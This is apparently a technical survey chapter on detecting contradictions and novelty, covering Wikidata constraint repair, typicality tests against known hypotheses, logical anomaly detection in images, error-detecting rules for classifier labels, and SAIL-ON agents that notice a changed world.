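A contradiction between existing categories can reveal that one is missing. Wikidata's editors placed a beer that mixes two styles under both "high fermentation beer" and "spontaneous fermentation beer", which are disjoint. The resulting violation showed that they needed a category for mixtures. If they had chosen only one style, there would have been no violation. Wikidata's classes of games avoid the problem by including games that combine chance and skill.

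### When none of the known models is right

Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, study how a system can tell that none of its models explains what it observes. In their setting, an unknown process produces a sequence of observations. The system has a finite set of hypotheses, each a program that could have generated the sequence, possibly using random coin flips. The system tries either to identify one hypothesis as correct or to reject them all, in which case it has found something novel.

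A hypothesis with no randomness predicts a fixed sequence, so a single wrong symbol is enough to reject it, which resembles a logical contradiction. When hypotheses involve randomness, a known process may still produce a surprising sequence, so somebody has to choose how much evidence is enough to reject a hypothesis.

When the true process is among the hypotheses and the system can tell them apart, Bayes' rule leads to the right one. On average, it takes a finite number of observations to reach any chosen level of confidence short of certainty. But when the true process is missing, Bayes' rule still settles on whichever known hypothesis fits best, so the system can be almost certain of a hypothesis that fits badly.

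The two ferry timetables from the discussion of Ortoleva's rule show how this happens. Under the Calais timetable, the ferry arrives at Calais on 99% of days, and under the Dunkirk timetable, it arrives at Dunkirk on 95%. The starting probabilities of the two timetables are 92% and 8%. Suppose the company adopts a third timetable that splits arrivals evenly between the ports, and after 20 days the ferry has arrived ten times at each.

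| | Calais timetable | Dunkirk timetable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability after 20 days | 0.0002% | 99.9998% |
| Average surprisal expected per arrival | 0.08 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Average surprisal observed per arrival | 3.33 bits | 2.20 bits |

Bayes' rule makes the system almost certain of the Dunkirk timetable. But under that timetable, the chance of ten or more arrivals at Calais in 20 days is about one in 90 million.

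Prijatelj and colleagues therefore add a separate check of whether the observations are typical of a known model, meaning that their average surprisal is close to what the model predicts. If they are not typical of any known model, the system concludes that an unknown process produced them. Prijatelj and colleagues prove that the average number of observations this check needs to reject every known model is finite.

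Observations can also be atypical because they are too regular. If the ferry arrives at Dunkirk 200 days in a row, no single arrival is surprising under the Dunkirk timetable, but about ten of them should have been at Calais. An alarm for improbable arrivals would miss this mismatch, but a check of whether the whole sequence's surprisal is typical would detect it.

Surprisal alone can still miss a bad fit. A fair-coin model gives every sequence of 20 tosses the same probability, so 20 heads in a row have exactly the expected surprisal. Comparing the observed share of heads with the predicted share reveals the bad fit. Prijatelj and colleagues also describe this kind of comparison.

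Their results assume that the set of hypotheses is finite and fixed, and that the process is *stationary*, meaning its statistics do not change over time, and *ergodic*, meaning one long run eventually reveals all of its behaviour. A record that spans a change of timetable is not stationary, so a ship monitor would have to consider the days after the change separately, without knowing in advance when the change happened. Only someone who knows the true process can calculate exactly how many observations the system will need. The theory also does not cover how to learn the missing model.

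### Filling the gaps

The simplest remedy is to write more constraints. In the "gene" case, a single disjointness statement exposed a mistake that affected thousands of classes. Software can help authors find constraints they forgot. For example, the printer ontology declares laser printers from HP and Apple disjoint, but not those from IBM. Seipel and colleagues give a query that flags this as a possible omission.

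But constraints need maintenance. Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations*, compared Wikidata's violations in 2019 and 2023 for 13 types of constraint. Some of these types require information to be present, so a violation can mean that information is missing rather than contradictory. Most of the new violations came from new constraints. Changes to the list of occupations allowed for cast members resolved 396,000 violations but created 863,000 others.

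Ferranti and colleagues also found that editors often delete constraints that cause many violations. When a constraint allowed a property only one value, 73% of the repairs deleted the constraint. When a constraint listed forbidden values, 92% of the repairs deleted the offending fact. Deleting a bad constraint stops its false alarms along with any correct ones.

Another option is to learn constraints from data or get them from a language model. *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a program that asks a language model whether two classes are disjoint. If the answer is yes, the program also marks their subclasses as disjoint. If the answer is no, it marks their superclasses as not disjoint. This greatly reduces the number of questions, but one wrong answer about two general classes can create thousands of false constraints. Constraints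 learned from data can encode accidental patterns.

In *WiCleanData*, Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026) used three language models to clean up Wikidata's class hierarchy. For each link between two classes, they asked the models whether each class was a kind of the other. Depending on the answers, their program kept the link, removed it or merged the two classes. It then simplified Wikidata's type constraints, which specify what kinds of things a property can apply to.

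Wikidata had about 6 million violations of these constraints, but many of the facts involved were correct. One correct fact listed *The Mask* as a notable work of Max, an animal actor. Peng and colleagues fixed this case by allowing any individual animal to have a notable work, which also makes the constraint less able to catch mistakes about animals. Their program then left out the 7% of facts that had missing or incorrect types. The result has no type violations, but the program could have removed true facts along with the errors, including facts about new kinds of things.

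A good constraint can expose an error from one report. Statistical checks usually need repeated observations, but they can detect some changes that no constraint covers. It therefore makes sense to start with a few general disjointness statements, which take little effort to write and cover many cases, and to use statistics for what they don't cover.

Statistics alone do not solve the vocabulary problem. If a ship monitor records every uncrewed boat as a fishing boat, a statistical check of its records will count them as fishing boats. Prijatelj and colleagues' framework includes an extra symbol, "?", for unknown observations. If the monitor could record "?" for vessels it did not recognise, the harbour authority could see that they were becoming more common before anyone had a name for them.

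## Checking rules when perception makes mistakes

A ship-monitoring system can have sound rules and still reason from a false premise, for example if it records an uncrewed survey boat as a fishing boat. A classifier, a program that assigns labels to its input, turns the camera's pixels into a label with a probability, such as "fishing boat, 70% likely". The solver takes its facts as given, so if the system keeps the label and drops the percentage, the solver treats the label as certain.

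A rule check can miss a violation when perception mislabels an object. Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive AI*, cite a robot in South Korea that mistook a man for a box and crushed him to death. A rule against gripping people would not have stopped the robot, because it had labelled the man as a box.

A wrong label can also make it look as if a rule has been broken. Suppose only ferries may use a certain berth, and a camera checks 999 ferries and one tanker there. If the classifier mislabels 2% of the ferries, it raises about 20 false alarms. The rule and the logic are correct, but about 20 of every 21 alarms come from the classifier's mistakes.

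When a scene appears to break a rule, the scene may be unusual or the system may have misread it. Belief revision has a similar problem, since a sensor may be at fault. Some researchers use violations to find unusual scenes, while others assume that the scene obeys the rules and use violations to find labels the system got wrong.

### Normal parts in the wrong combination

In 2022, Bergmann and colleagues released MVTec LOCO, a factory inspection benchmark with 3,644 images of five kinds of product. It separates *structural* anomalies, such as scratches and dents, from *logical* ones, in which parts are missing, extra or wrongly combined. One product is a box with 15 compartments, each of which should hold exactly one pushpin. Two undamaged pushpins in one compartment are a logical anomaly, as is an orange on the label of a bottle of cherry juice.

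Many detectors compare small patches of an image with patches from normal images. This works for scratches, but every patch of a logical anomaly can look normal. *LogiCo* (Zhang, Xu and Zhou, 2026) reports that PatchCore, a well-known detector of this kind, has an AUROC of 0.991 on an older benchmark of mostly structural defects but only 0.756 on MVTec LOCO. The paper's own detector reaches 0.963. It divides each image into components, such as fruit and background, then deletes, swaps or duplicates components in its map of the image. One network learns to undo these changes, and another learns to detect wrong counts.

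This detector isn't given the rule that a compartment holds one pushpin and has to learn it from normal images, so "logical" describes the anomalies rather than the method. Detectors that learn this way can also learn things unrelated to the rule. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) darkened some test images and zoomed out on others, leaving the product itself unchanged. On logical anomalies, the AUROC of two of the strongest detectors fell sharply, from 0.977 to 0.681 for CSAD and from 0.964 to 0.623 for SALAD. Both score an image partly by its distance from normal training images, so a dim picture of a correct product can look anomalous.

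Efe and Temizel's alternative starts from a written description of the product:

1. A person describes a correct product, including how many parts it has and where they belong.
2. A language model proposes 20 ways to break the description and writes an editing instruction for each.
3. An image editor applies one instruction to each normal image, and people discard the edits that failed.
4. A classifier learns to tell the edited images from the normal ones. It then scores new images without comparing them with stored normal ones.

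This classifier scored 0.949 on the original test images and 0.941 on the altered set. It was trained with changes in brightness and zoom, but when trained without them it still scored 0.932 and 0.925. The classifier is slightly worse than the best detectors on the original images and far better on the altered ones. Because Efe and Temizel simulated the changes in lighting and camera position, they make no claim about real ones.

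Checking for logical anomalies can worsen detection when the data contains none. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) reports that a detector scored 0.991 on a purely structural benchmark with its logical checks switched off, and 0.784 with them on.

### Learning to judge a rule without seeing it broken

If a designer can state the rule exactly, a network can learn to judge whether an image obeys it. But the training data may contain no violations to learn from. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, propose a way around this, which they call chimera training. One of their rules for home videos is that if a baby appears, it is in front of an adult and an adult is watching it. The method works as follows:

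1. A network learns to recognise each concept, such as "baby" or "adult watching baby", from labelled videos. It summarises each video as a list of numbers, the video's *features*.
2. A program turns the rule into a graph with the concepts at the bottom. Each "and", "or", "if … then" or "if and only if" becomes a node above them. Here, an "and" node joins the two conditions about the adult, and an "if … then" node at the top connects "baby" to the result. A link can also carry a "not".
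3. Each node gets a *gate*, a small network that takes in features from the nodes below. It outputs new features and the probability that its part of the rule is true.
4. The gates learn from the bottom up. Since the labels show which concepts are present, ordinary logic supplies the correct answer for every node.
5. For a new video, the system computes the probability that the whole rule holds. The lower this is, the higher the anomaly score.

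Step 4 fails if every training video satisfies the rule, because the correct output at the top is then always "true". A gate that outputs "true" regardless of the video makes no mistakes in training.

Chimera training solves this by joining features from different videos. Suppose video 1 shows a baby with an attentive adult, and video 2 shows neither.

| Features for "baby" | Features for "in front of an adult and watched" | Correct answer |
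| --- | --- | --- |
| Video 1 (true) | Video 1 (true) | Rule holds |
| Video 2 (false) | Video 2 (false) | Rule holds |
| Video 2 (false) | Video 1 (true) | Rule holds |
| Video 1 (true) | Video 2 (false) | Rule broken |

The last row is an example of a violation, although neither video shows an unattended baby, so nobody has to generate a realistic picture of one. The answer is exact because it follows from the labels and the meaning of "if … then". In use, both halves come from the same video, so the gates have to apply what they learned from mismatched pairs to matched ones. Adding ordinary matched pairs to the training made little difference.

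Rules of the form "if A then B" suit anomaly detection because they are broken only when A is true and B is false. If A is "a baby appears", the rule holds for every video without a baby, and the system raises no alarm. A rule of the form "A and B" would be false for all of those videos. Ascárate and colleagues also multiply the anomaly score by the probability that A is true, which lowers the score when the detection of a baby is uncertain.

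### What chimera training achieved

The main baseline uses the same concept recogniser but no gates. It treats the concepts as independent, so the probability that a video breaks "if A then B" is

p(A) × (1 − p(B)).

The formula can be badly wrong when concepts depend on each other. Take the rule "if two objects collide, they collide in the first half of the video". Suppose it is unclear whether two objects collided, but any collision certainly happened in the first half. The recogniser then assigns both concepts a probability of 0.5. The rule cannot be broken here, but the formula gives a violation a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

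Ascárate and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated videos of colliding objects (CLEVRER), photographs (OpenImages) and home videos (VidOR). The table shows the AUROC for each dataset, averaged over the rules.

| Method | CLEVRER | OpenImages | VidOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts treated as independent | 0.750 | 0.821 | 0.490 |
| Gates, normal examples only | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
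| Gates, chimera training | 0.833 | 0.899 | 0.724 |
| One undivided network, chimera training | 0.829 | 0.893 | 0.708 |

As expected, the gates learned to classify everything as normal when trained only on normal examples. The undivided network, which evaluates the whole rule at once, did almost as well as the gates when trained with chimera examples. Ascárate and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from the examples rather than from the graph. The graph is still useful because it shows which part of a rule failed and lets other rules containing the same part reuse its gate.

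The gain was largest on VidOR, where the concept recogniser was weak and the baseline did no better than guessing. The gates use the recogniser's features instead of its final outputs, and the features evidently contain information that the outputs leave out. But even with an AUROC of 0.724, a randomly chosen violation scores lower than a randomly chosen normal video more than a quarter of the time.

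The independence formula was nearly perfect on still images of simple shapes, with an average AUROC of 0.9995 for concepts such as "there is a blue sphere". Ascárate and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the formula does worse on CLEVRER because events there depend on each other. But events are also harder to recognise, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause. In the CLEVRER videos, the recogniser's AUROC was 0.991 for a blue sphere and 0.758 for a collision between a sphere and a cube. A designer with simple scenes and a good recogniser may not need gates.

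Ascárate and colleagues state two main limits. If the vocabulary lacks a concept that the true rule needs, the rule will either never fail or fail constantly. Rules that a program derives from data may reflect accidental patterns and penalise legitimate but uncommon cases. The researchers also say that a gate's output does not prove that an image breaks a rule.

The researchers' own tests show how much the second limit matters. One CLEVRER rule, which a program derived from co-occurrences, held in 1,041 cases and failed in 1,015. In OpenImages, the researchers automatically added broader labels to narrower ones, so every palm tree was also labelled as a tree. No image could then break the rule "if there is a palm tree, there is a tree", so they tested the reverse, "if there is a tree, there is a palm tree". Their validation images included 3,611 with a tree and 122 with a palm tree, so nearly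 every picture of a tree counted as an anomaly. The experiments therefore measure how well a network can evaluate a given rule, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would find violations of a rule that people believe and that rarely fails.

### Using broken rules to find misread labels

An early system treated a broken rule as a sign of a wrong label. Pasini and Baralis (2019), in *Detecting Anomalies in Image Classification by Means of Semantic Relationships*, derived rules about pairs of objects from 20,000 hand-labelled images, such as "the ceiling is never below the floor", and used them to check the labels that a neural network gave to new images. In one image, the network had labelled a door as ceiling, directly beneath a region it had labelled as wall. A ceiling directly beneath a wall had a likelihood below 1%.

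Pasini and Baralis counted an object as misread if the network had labelled less than 75% of its pixels correctly. With strict settings, 65% of the objects their system flagged were misread, and it found 36% of all misread objects. With looser settings, the figures were 62% and 52%. This is a modest success, because their results imply that about 47% of all objects were misread. The system also cannot recognise a scene that really is odd.

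More recent systems learn *error-detecting rules*, which specify when to distrust a particular label from a particular model. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) gives the example of a model that labels cars by make and by country. If it labels a car both "Toyota" and "US", a rule can treat the Toyota label as an error and erase it. The rule's condition in this example is the label "US", but conditions can also come from another model or from knowledge about the sensor.

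Proofs establish what such a rule can and cannot do. *Precision* is the share of a model's Toyota labels that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real Toyotas that it labels as Toyotas. Suppose there are 100 real Toyotas, and the model labels 100 cars as Toyotas, 80 of them correctly. Precision and recall are then both 80%. Of the 100 labelled cars, 20 also have the "US" label, and 12 of these 20 are not Toyotas.

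If the rule erases the 20 labels, 80 remain, of which 72 are correct, so precision rises to 90%. In general, if q is the share of Toyota labels that meet the condition, the change in precision is

q / (1 − q) × (error rate under the condition − overall error rate).

Here that is 0.2/0.8 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.1. The rule therefore improves precision exactly when the model is wrong more often under the condition than overall. Recall falls to 72% because the rule also erased eight correct labels, and erasing labels can never raise recall.

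Replacing the label is harder than erasing it. Suppose 7 of the 20 cars are Dodges, more than any other make except Toyota. If the model's existing Dodge labels are 85% correct, relabelling all 20 cars as Dodges adds a group that is only 35% correct, which lowers the precision of the Dodge label. Shakarian and colleagues prove that relabelling can't raise a label's precision unless the new group is more accurate than the label's existing uses. This helps explain why, in earlier experiments, errors were often easier to detect than to correct.

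They also suggest that conditions based on logical inconsistencies keep working when the environment changes. This seems too strong. If a Toyota can't be a US car, then at least one label is wrong when a car gets both, but the inconsistency doesn't show which one. In a country where the model often gives the "US" label by mistake, most of the Toyota labels that the rule erases could be correct.

### Combining several imperfect models

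If erasing one model's labels leaves gaps, another model may be able to fill them. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to environments that none of the models saw in training. The method treats "we can trust this model when it reports this class" as a hypothesis to accept or reject. Error-detecting rules first remove suspicious labels. The method then looks for the set of hypotheses that assigns the most labels while keeping the rate of conflicts below a threshold. A conflict occurs when one object gets two incompatible labels.

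For example, suppose one model learned from foggy images and another from snowy ones, and both look at the same four objects.

| Object | Fog model | Snow model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| 2 | Vehicle | Pedestrian |
| 3 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| 4 | Nothing | Pedestrian |

There are four hypotheses, one for each model and class. Accepting all of them makes object 2 both a vehicle and a pedestrian. If the threshold allows no conflicts, the method must reject either the fog model's vehicles or the snow model's pedestrians. In Reiter's terms, these two hypotheses form a conflict set. Rejecting the snow model's pedestrians would leave object 4 without a label, while rejecting the fog model's vehicles leaves all four objects labelled, because the snow model also recognises object 1. The method therefore rejects the fog model's vehicles and concludes that object 2 is a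 pedestrian.

The table doesn't show that this is true. The method selects the snow model because its labels cover more objects, and a model that detected pedestrians everywhere would have the same advantage. The selection also depends heavily on the error-detecting rules. If one of them had removed the snow model's label for object 4, perhaps because the object was too large to be a pedestrian, both choices would have assigned three labels and the method would have had no basis for selecting one over the other.

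Leiva and colleagues tested the method on simulated aerial images. They trained six models, one each for rain, snow, fog, dust, falling leaves and clear weather, and tested them on 15 sets of images, most with mixtures of weather. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. An exact version of the method had the highest F1 score on all 15 sets, averaging about 0.47, compared with 0.42 for the best single model and 0.20 for a majority vote. On average, it improved on the best single model by 13.6%. A faster version that makes one choice at a time was usually less accurate.

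These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a truly unfamiliar place. Leiva and colleagues used the true positions of the objects to decide which of the models' detections referred to the same object. The method also worked best with a conflict threshold between 0.1 and 0.3, and a user without labelled images from the new environment would have to guess the threshold.

*Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) presents error-detecting rules that need less knowledge of the environment. Earlier rules relied on hand-written conditions, such as the usual size of a pedestrian, while the new ones use only the perception model's internal features. For each class, a program groups the features of the model's training detections into three clusters. A new detection looks suspicious if, for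 example, it is far from the clusters of the class the model assigned it. These rules led to F1 scores within 0.002 of those from the hand-written conditions. On average, with these rules, the program that estimates the errors found only 19% of them, and 74% of the detections it flagged were real errors.

With new detection models and no interference, the method no longer beat voting. The exact version averaged an F1 of 0.63 and the faster one 0.64, the same as a vote among the models that had detected the object. Both the models and the voting rules had changed since 2025, so it is unclear why the earlier advantage disappeared.

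The method did better than voting in a simulated attack that made three of the six models give the same wrong label to a chosen share of objects. When the attack targeted at least 40% of objects, the exact version matched or beat the vote on every test set. At 90%, its average F1 was 0.42, against 0.35 for the vote. This could also matter without an attack, since models with similar training may make similar mistakes.

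Before the comparison, Leiva and colleagues removed detections that matched no real object, again using the true positions. A deployed system couldn't do this, and they list automating it as future work. The method also chooses only among labels the models have given, so it cannot identify an object that every model gets wrong.

A final test combined one model for colour images with another for infrared. The two almost never contradicted each other, so the method had little to resolve and scored the same as voting, with an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.68 for the infrared model alone. If two models give an object the same wrong label, a check that only compares their labels cannot detect the mistake.

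## Whether explicit models help agents notice that the world has changed

An agent that works in one place for months has to notice when the place changes. If its beliefs are explicit, it can predict what should happen next, and a failed prediction points to a particular belief that may be out of date. Researchers have tested whether this makes agents better at noticing novelties, and many of their experiments come from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

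### The SAIL-ON test

The programme is called Science of AI and Learning for Open-world Novelty, or SAIL-ON. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) describes how its tests work. A trial is a series of episodes, such as games or days. The first episodes take place in the world the agent has learned. The testers then change something without telling the agent when, and the change lasts until the trial ends. Ideally, the agent's developers do not know what the changes are until the evaluation is over. Research groups have built tests on this pattern for Minecraft, Monopoly, Angry Birds and other games.

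The main scores are:

- **Correct detections:** the share of trials in which the agent reports a change after it has happened and not before.
- **False alarms:** the share of trials in which the agent reports a change too early.
- **Delay:** the number of episodes between the change and the report, averaged over the correctly detected trials.
- **Recovered performance:** the agent's score after the change, divided by the score of a standard agent before it.

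The delay score leaves out trials in which the agent never reports the change, so an agent that reports only obvious changes looks fast. The false-alarm score depends on how many episodes come before the change. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of episodes will raise a false alarm before the change in about 11% of trials if the change comes after 12 episodes, and in about 33% if it comes after 40.

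### An agent that checks everything it believes

*A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that closely follows the logical definition of an anomaly. The agent has to make a pogo stick in Polycraft, a modified version of Minecraft, by breaking trees into logs, turning the logs into planks and sticks, building a tree tap, and collecting rubber. Its knowledge base contains facts about materials and rules about what each action does.

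After every action, the agent adds the expected effects to its knowledge base, requests a full description of its surroundings from the game, and compares the description with the knowledge base. The agent is using state expectations, the broadest kind described earlier. It reports a novelty if the description contains something it has never seen, or if an action had a different effect from the one it predicted. If a familiar kind of tree appears in a new place, the agent updates its beliefs without reporting a novelty.

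In one test, a fence appeared around the crafting table as soon as the agent had collected its ingredients. The knowledge base recorded those squares as air, and a square can hold only one kind of block, so the fence contradicted the agent's beliefs. The agent reported the fence and assumed it could break through, because it treats every material as breakable unless told otherwise. It then made a new plan and finished the pogo stick. In another test, the researchers gave the agent a rule that a fence would appear, but none did. The agent reported the missing fence, which a detector of unfamiliar objects could not have done.

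An outside team that knew nothing about the agent's design then wrote 180 scenarios. The agent raised no false alarms and detected the change in 84.5% of trials. It detected new kinds of object in 90% to 100% of trials, depending on the difficulty, but changes to the properties of familiar objects in only 64% to 68%. Muhammad and colleagues had expected it to detect everything. They traced the failures to changes in things the agent had no beliefs about, such as the material of the boundary walls. No observation of the walls could contradict the knowledge base, just as no report could contradict the knowledge base that listed tankers and ferries without making them disjoint.

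The game also helps explain why the agent raised no false alarms. Polycraft gives the agent the correct name of every block, so it never had to handle camera errors, and most actions always have the same result.

### Comparing a predicted course of events with the real one

Exact agreement is impossible when objects move continuously and measurements contain errors. HYDRA, a framework that Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, describe, therefore measures how far events depart from a prediction. The designer writes a model in PDDL+, a planning language that covers the agent's actions and also processes outside its control, such as a ball falling under gravity. HYDRA simulates its plan with this model, carries it out, and computes an inconsistency score,

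C = (1/n) Σ γⁱ ‖sᵢ − ŝᵢ‖,

where n is the number of steps, sᵢ is the observed state at step i, and ŝᵢ is the predicted one. The factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later differences count for less. This keeps small errors that build up over time from dominating the score. If C exceeds a threshold, HYDRA treats the model as out of date. The predictions come from explicit rules, but the alarm depends on a threshold that the designer sets by hand, as in the statistical definition.

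Mohan and colleagues adapted the score to each of three worlds.

| World | What the score compares | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole++, a cart that balances a pole in three dimensions | Position of the cart and angle of the pole | 0.009 |
| Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds | Which pigs survive and how high each bird flies | 10 |
| PogoStick, the Polycraft task | Mainly the number of objects | 2 |

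In Science Birds, one wrong prediction about whether a pig survives adds 50 to the score, so it exceeds the threshold by itself.

After an alarm, HYDRA searches for a repair by changing a number in the model in fixed steps and repeating the simulation until the score falls below the threshold. When Mohan and colleagues made the cart ten times heavier, one search added 9 to the cart's original mass of 1. The agent's performance had dropped to about 40% of the maximum, but returned to nearly 100% in as few as six episodes. A neural network that learned by trial and error dropped to about 20% and had reached only about 40% after 300 more episodes.

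This is strong evidence that a nearly correct model makes recovery fast, but HYDRA had several advantages. Its designers had supplied the equations of motion, so only one number was wrong, and the cart's mass was on their list of numbers that HYDRA could adjust. They also chose changes they expected the method to handle. The neural network had no separate change detector, so the comparison tests how well the systems adapt to a change more than whether they notice it. Mohan and colleagues judged the inconsistency score by the repairs that followed, and reported no separate detection or false-alarm rates for it.

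Predicting outcomes also helps an agent detect changes that benefit it, as the PogoStick test shows. The testers made trees produce two to five times as many logs as usual, which let the agent finish with fewer actions. HYDRA updated its model after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000. Anderson and colleagues' grid experiments showed that an agent that monitors only its rewards can miss a beneficial change. HYDRA detected the extra logs because they contradicted its prediction.

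HYDRA also has a monitor that works without an explicit model. In Science Birds, a neural network predicts the reward for each shot, and a large prediction error suggests that the world has changed. When birds stopped falling under gravity, this monitor's AUROC was 0.909. For five of the nine changes tested, including a storm and a new type of bird, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. Some of these changes may have had little effect on the reward.

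### How many failures to wait for

Science Birds is hard to model, and HYDRA's predictions sometimes fail even when nothing has changed. Its agent therefore waits until the inconsistency score or the reward error has been too high for more than three episodes in a row before it concludes that the world has changed. It doesn't wait if it sees an unknown object. Any agent that relies on fallible rules must also choose how many failures to wait for.

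Suppose a rule fails by chance in 10% of episodes. After a large change in the world it fails in 80%, and after a small one in 30%. If the agent raises an alarm after k failures in a row, and failures are independent, the average wait for an alarm is

(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p) · pᵏ) episodes,

where p is the chance of failure in each episode.

| Failures in a row | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait after a large change | Average wait after a small change |
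| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 110 | 2.8 | 14 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 4.8 | 51 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 7.2 | 175 |

Waiting for four failures in a row instead of one makes false alarms about a thousand times rarer and delays detecting a large change by only six episodes. But the agent takes 175 episodes on average to detect the small change, because each success resets the count. HYDRA's trials in Science Birds lasted 30 episodes, so an agent would usually miss such a change.

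Raymaker and colleagues' ship monitor avoids the resets by counting failures within a period. In a block of 20 episodes, the chance of at least six failures is about 1% if nothing has changed and 58% after the small change. Both methods work less well if false failures come in clusters, such as the four in a row that a dirty camera lens could cause.

### When the change is in somebody else's behaviour

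In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested a more elaborate agent in a Polycraft world with several rooms, traders, and a rival who competes for the same materials. The basic agent uses a knowledge base and a planner. It flags a possible novelty when it cannot find a plan, when a condition for an action unexpectedly fails, or when an action's effects differ from what the agent predicted.

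Goel and colleagues then added a neural network that had learned how each type of character normally behaves. It flags any action to which it assigns a very low probability for that type. They also added a component that uses trial and error to learn a new way to carry out an action when everything else has failed.

The test covered 288 changes, 72 of which the developers had not seen. Each change appeared in three trials of 50 episodes each and began after 5 to 20 episodes. The table gives percentages of trials, except for the last column, which gives the percentage of post-change episodes in which the agent made its pogo stick.

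| Agent | Correct detections | False alarms | Task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic agent | 83.3 | 3.2 | 64.4 |
| With the behaviour model | 86.1 | 6.1 | 64.0 |
| With trial-and-error learning | 84.7 | 2.3 | 66.6 |
| With both | 88.7 | 1.6 | 61.9 |
| Images only | 56.6 | 34.1 | – |

Goel and colleagues ran each version only once, so small differences between the first four rows may be due to chance. The behaviour model's effect is clearer in the results for particular kinds of change.

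| What changed | Detected by the basic agent | Detected with the behaviour model | Task completed by the basic agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New objects | 95.9 | 88.9 | 82.9 |
| New characters | 92.3 | 96.3 | 52.6 |
| Familiar characters' actions | 61.1 | 74.1 | 94.4 |
| Familiar characters' goals | 70.0 | 95.6 | 81.2 |
| The environment as a whole | 92.2 | 95.5 | 41.1 |

The basic agent was poor at detecting that a familiar character had new goals because it had few expectations about what other characters would do. In one scenario, it did not notice that the rival had begun to collect diamonds first, but it did well anyway because its own plan happened to start with diamonds. The behaviour model flagged the rival's early mining as unlikely, so the agent could respond deliberately.

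The behaviour model can also miss changes that show only when the agent tests for them. In another scenario, the rival became willing to trade but behaved as usual unless the agent approached it. The model never detected this because it relies on passive observation, and the agent would have had to approach the rival with an offer to discover the change.

Detecting a change did not ensure that the agent could handle it. The basic agent detected 92% of changes to the environment but completed its task in only 41% of the episodes that followed. It missed many changes in characters' actions but still completed 94% of its tasks, because most of those changes did not interfere with them. The version with both additions had the best detection rate and the worst completion rate. Goel and colleagues suggest that this version's experiments altered how other characters behaved, which triggered more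 alarms and then more experiments.

The agent that used only images was much worse at detecting changes, but this comparison doesn't isolate the value of explicit beliefs. The basic agent received the names and positions of objects from the game, while the image detector had to find small and partly hidden objects in pictures. Goel and colleagues had also set the image detector's threshold using known changes, at a level where 95% of its alarms were correct. Only 85% of its alarms were correct on changes that an outside team had designed.

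### A detector that has no rules

OTACON, the system that Holder and colleagues tested, monitors homes. Motion, door, light and temperature sensors produce readings, and a classifier has to recognise which of 11 activities the resident is engaged in, such as cooking or sleeping. OTACON runs alongside the classifier and looks for changes as follows:

1. It builds a probability model from the classifier's training data. The model sorts the features of the data into groups that vary together. Within each group, it sorts the records into categories, and it reserves some probability for categories it has not seen.
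2. It computes the surprisal of each new record under this model.
3. A change-point test looks for a shift in the distribution of these surprisals. One strange record is therefore not enough to raise an alarm.
4. If the test finds a shift, it estimates when the shift began. OTACON discards the new data from before that point and retrains the classifier on what came afterwards, provided that the classifier's accuracy has suffered.

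OTACON has explicit probabilities but no statements such as "the resident sleeps in the bedroom". An alarm therefore indicates roughly when the world changed, but does not identify a belief that has become false.

Holder and colleagues compared OTACON with two standard methods for detecting drift, meaning a change in the data over time. They ran 90 trials for each of eight changes. Each trial covered 200 days, with the change between days 30 and 50. The data came from four real homes, and a generator trained on real readings produced as many days as the test needed. The table includes the better of the two standard methods, which tests each feature separately and raises an alarm once 60% of them have changed. All figures except the delay are percentages of trials.

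| Change | OTACON: correct detections | OTACON: false alarms | OTACON: delay in days | Feature test: correct detections | Feature test: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More sensors switch on | 17 | 0 | 103 | 22 | 78 |
| The resident's routine shifts by months | 94 | 3 | 14 | 12 | 88 |
| Another person's behaviour is mixed in | 90 | 2 | 7 | 89 | 11 |
| Sensors in one room switch off | 17 | 1 | 95 | 37 | 63 |
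| Visitors arrive | 91 | 9 | 1 | 87 | 14 |
| Cold makes motion sensors misfire | 57 | 11 | 37 | 90 | 9 |
| The resident pretends to go out | 87 | 0 | 19 | 28 | 72 |
| Daily activities speed up | 22 | 0 | 48 | 29 | 71 |

On average, OTACON correctly detected 59% of the changes and raised false alarms in 3% of trials. The feature test detected 49% and raised false alarms in 51% of trials. The method that monitors the classifier's errors raised false alarms in 87% of trials because the classifier's accuracy varied widely from day to day. The researchers had already tuned the last two methods, which raised an alarm almost immediately with their usual settings.

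Holder and colleagues attribute OTACON's advantage to its model of how features occur together. A statistical detector needs the same kind of knowledge to detect the Rotterdam–Singapore pair. The feature test did better when the cold made sensors misfire. The cold affected sensors throughout the house, which suited a test that counts altered features.

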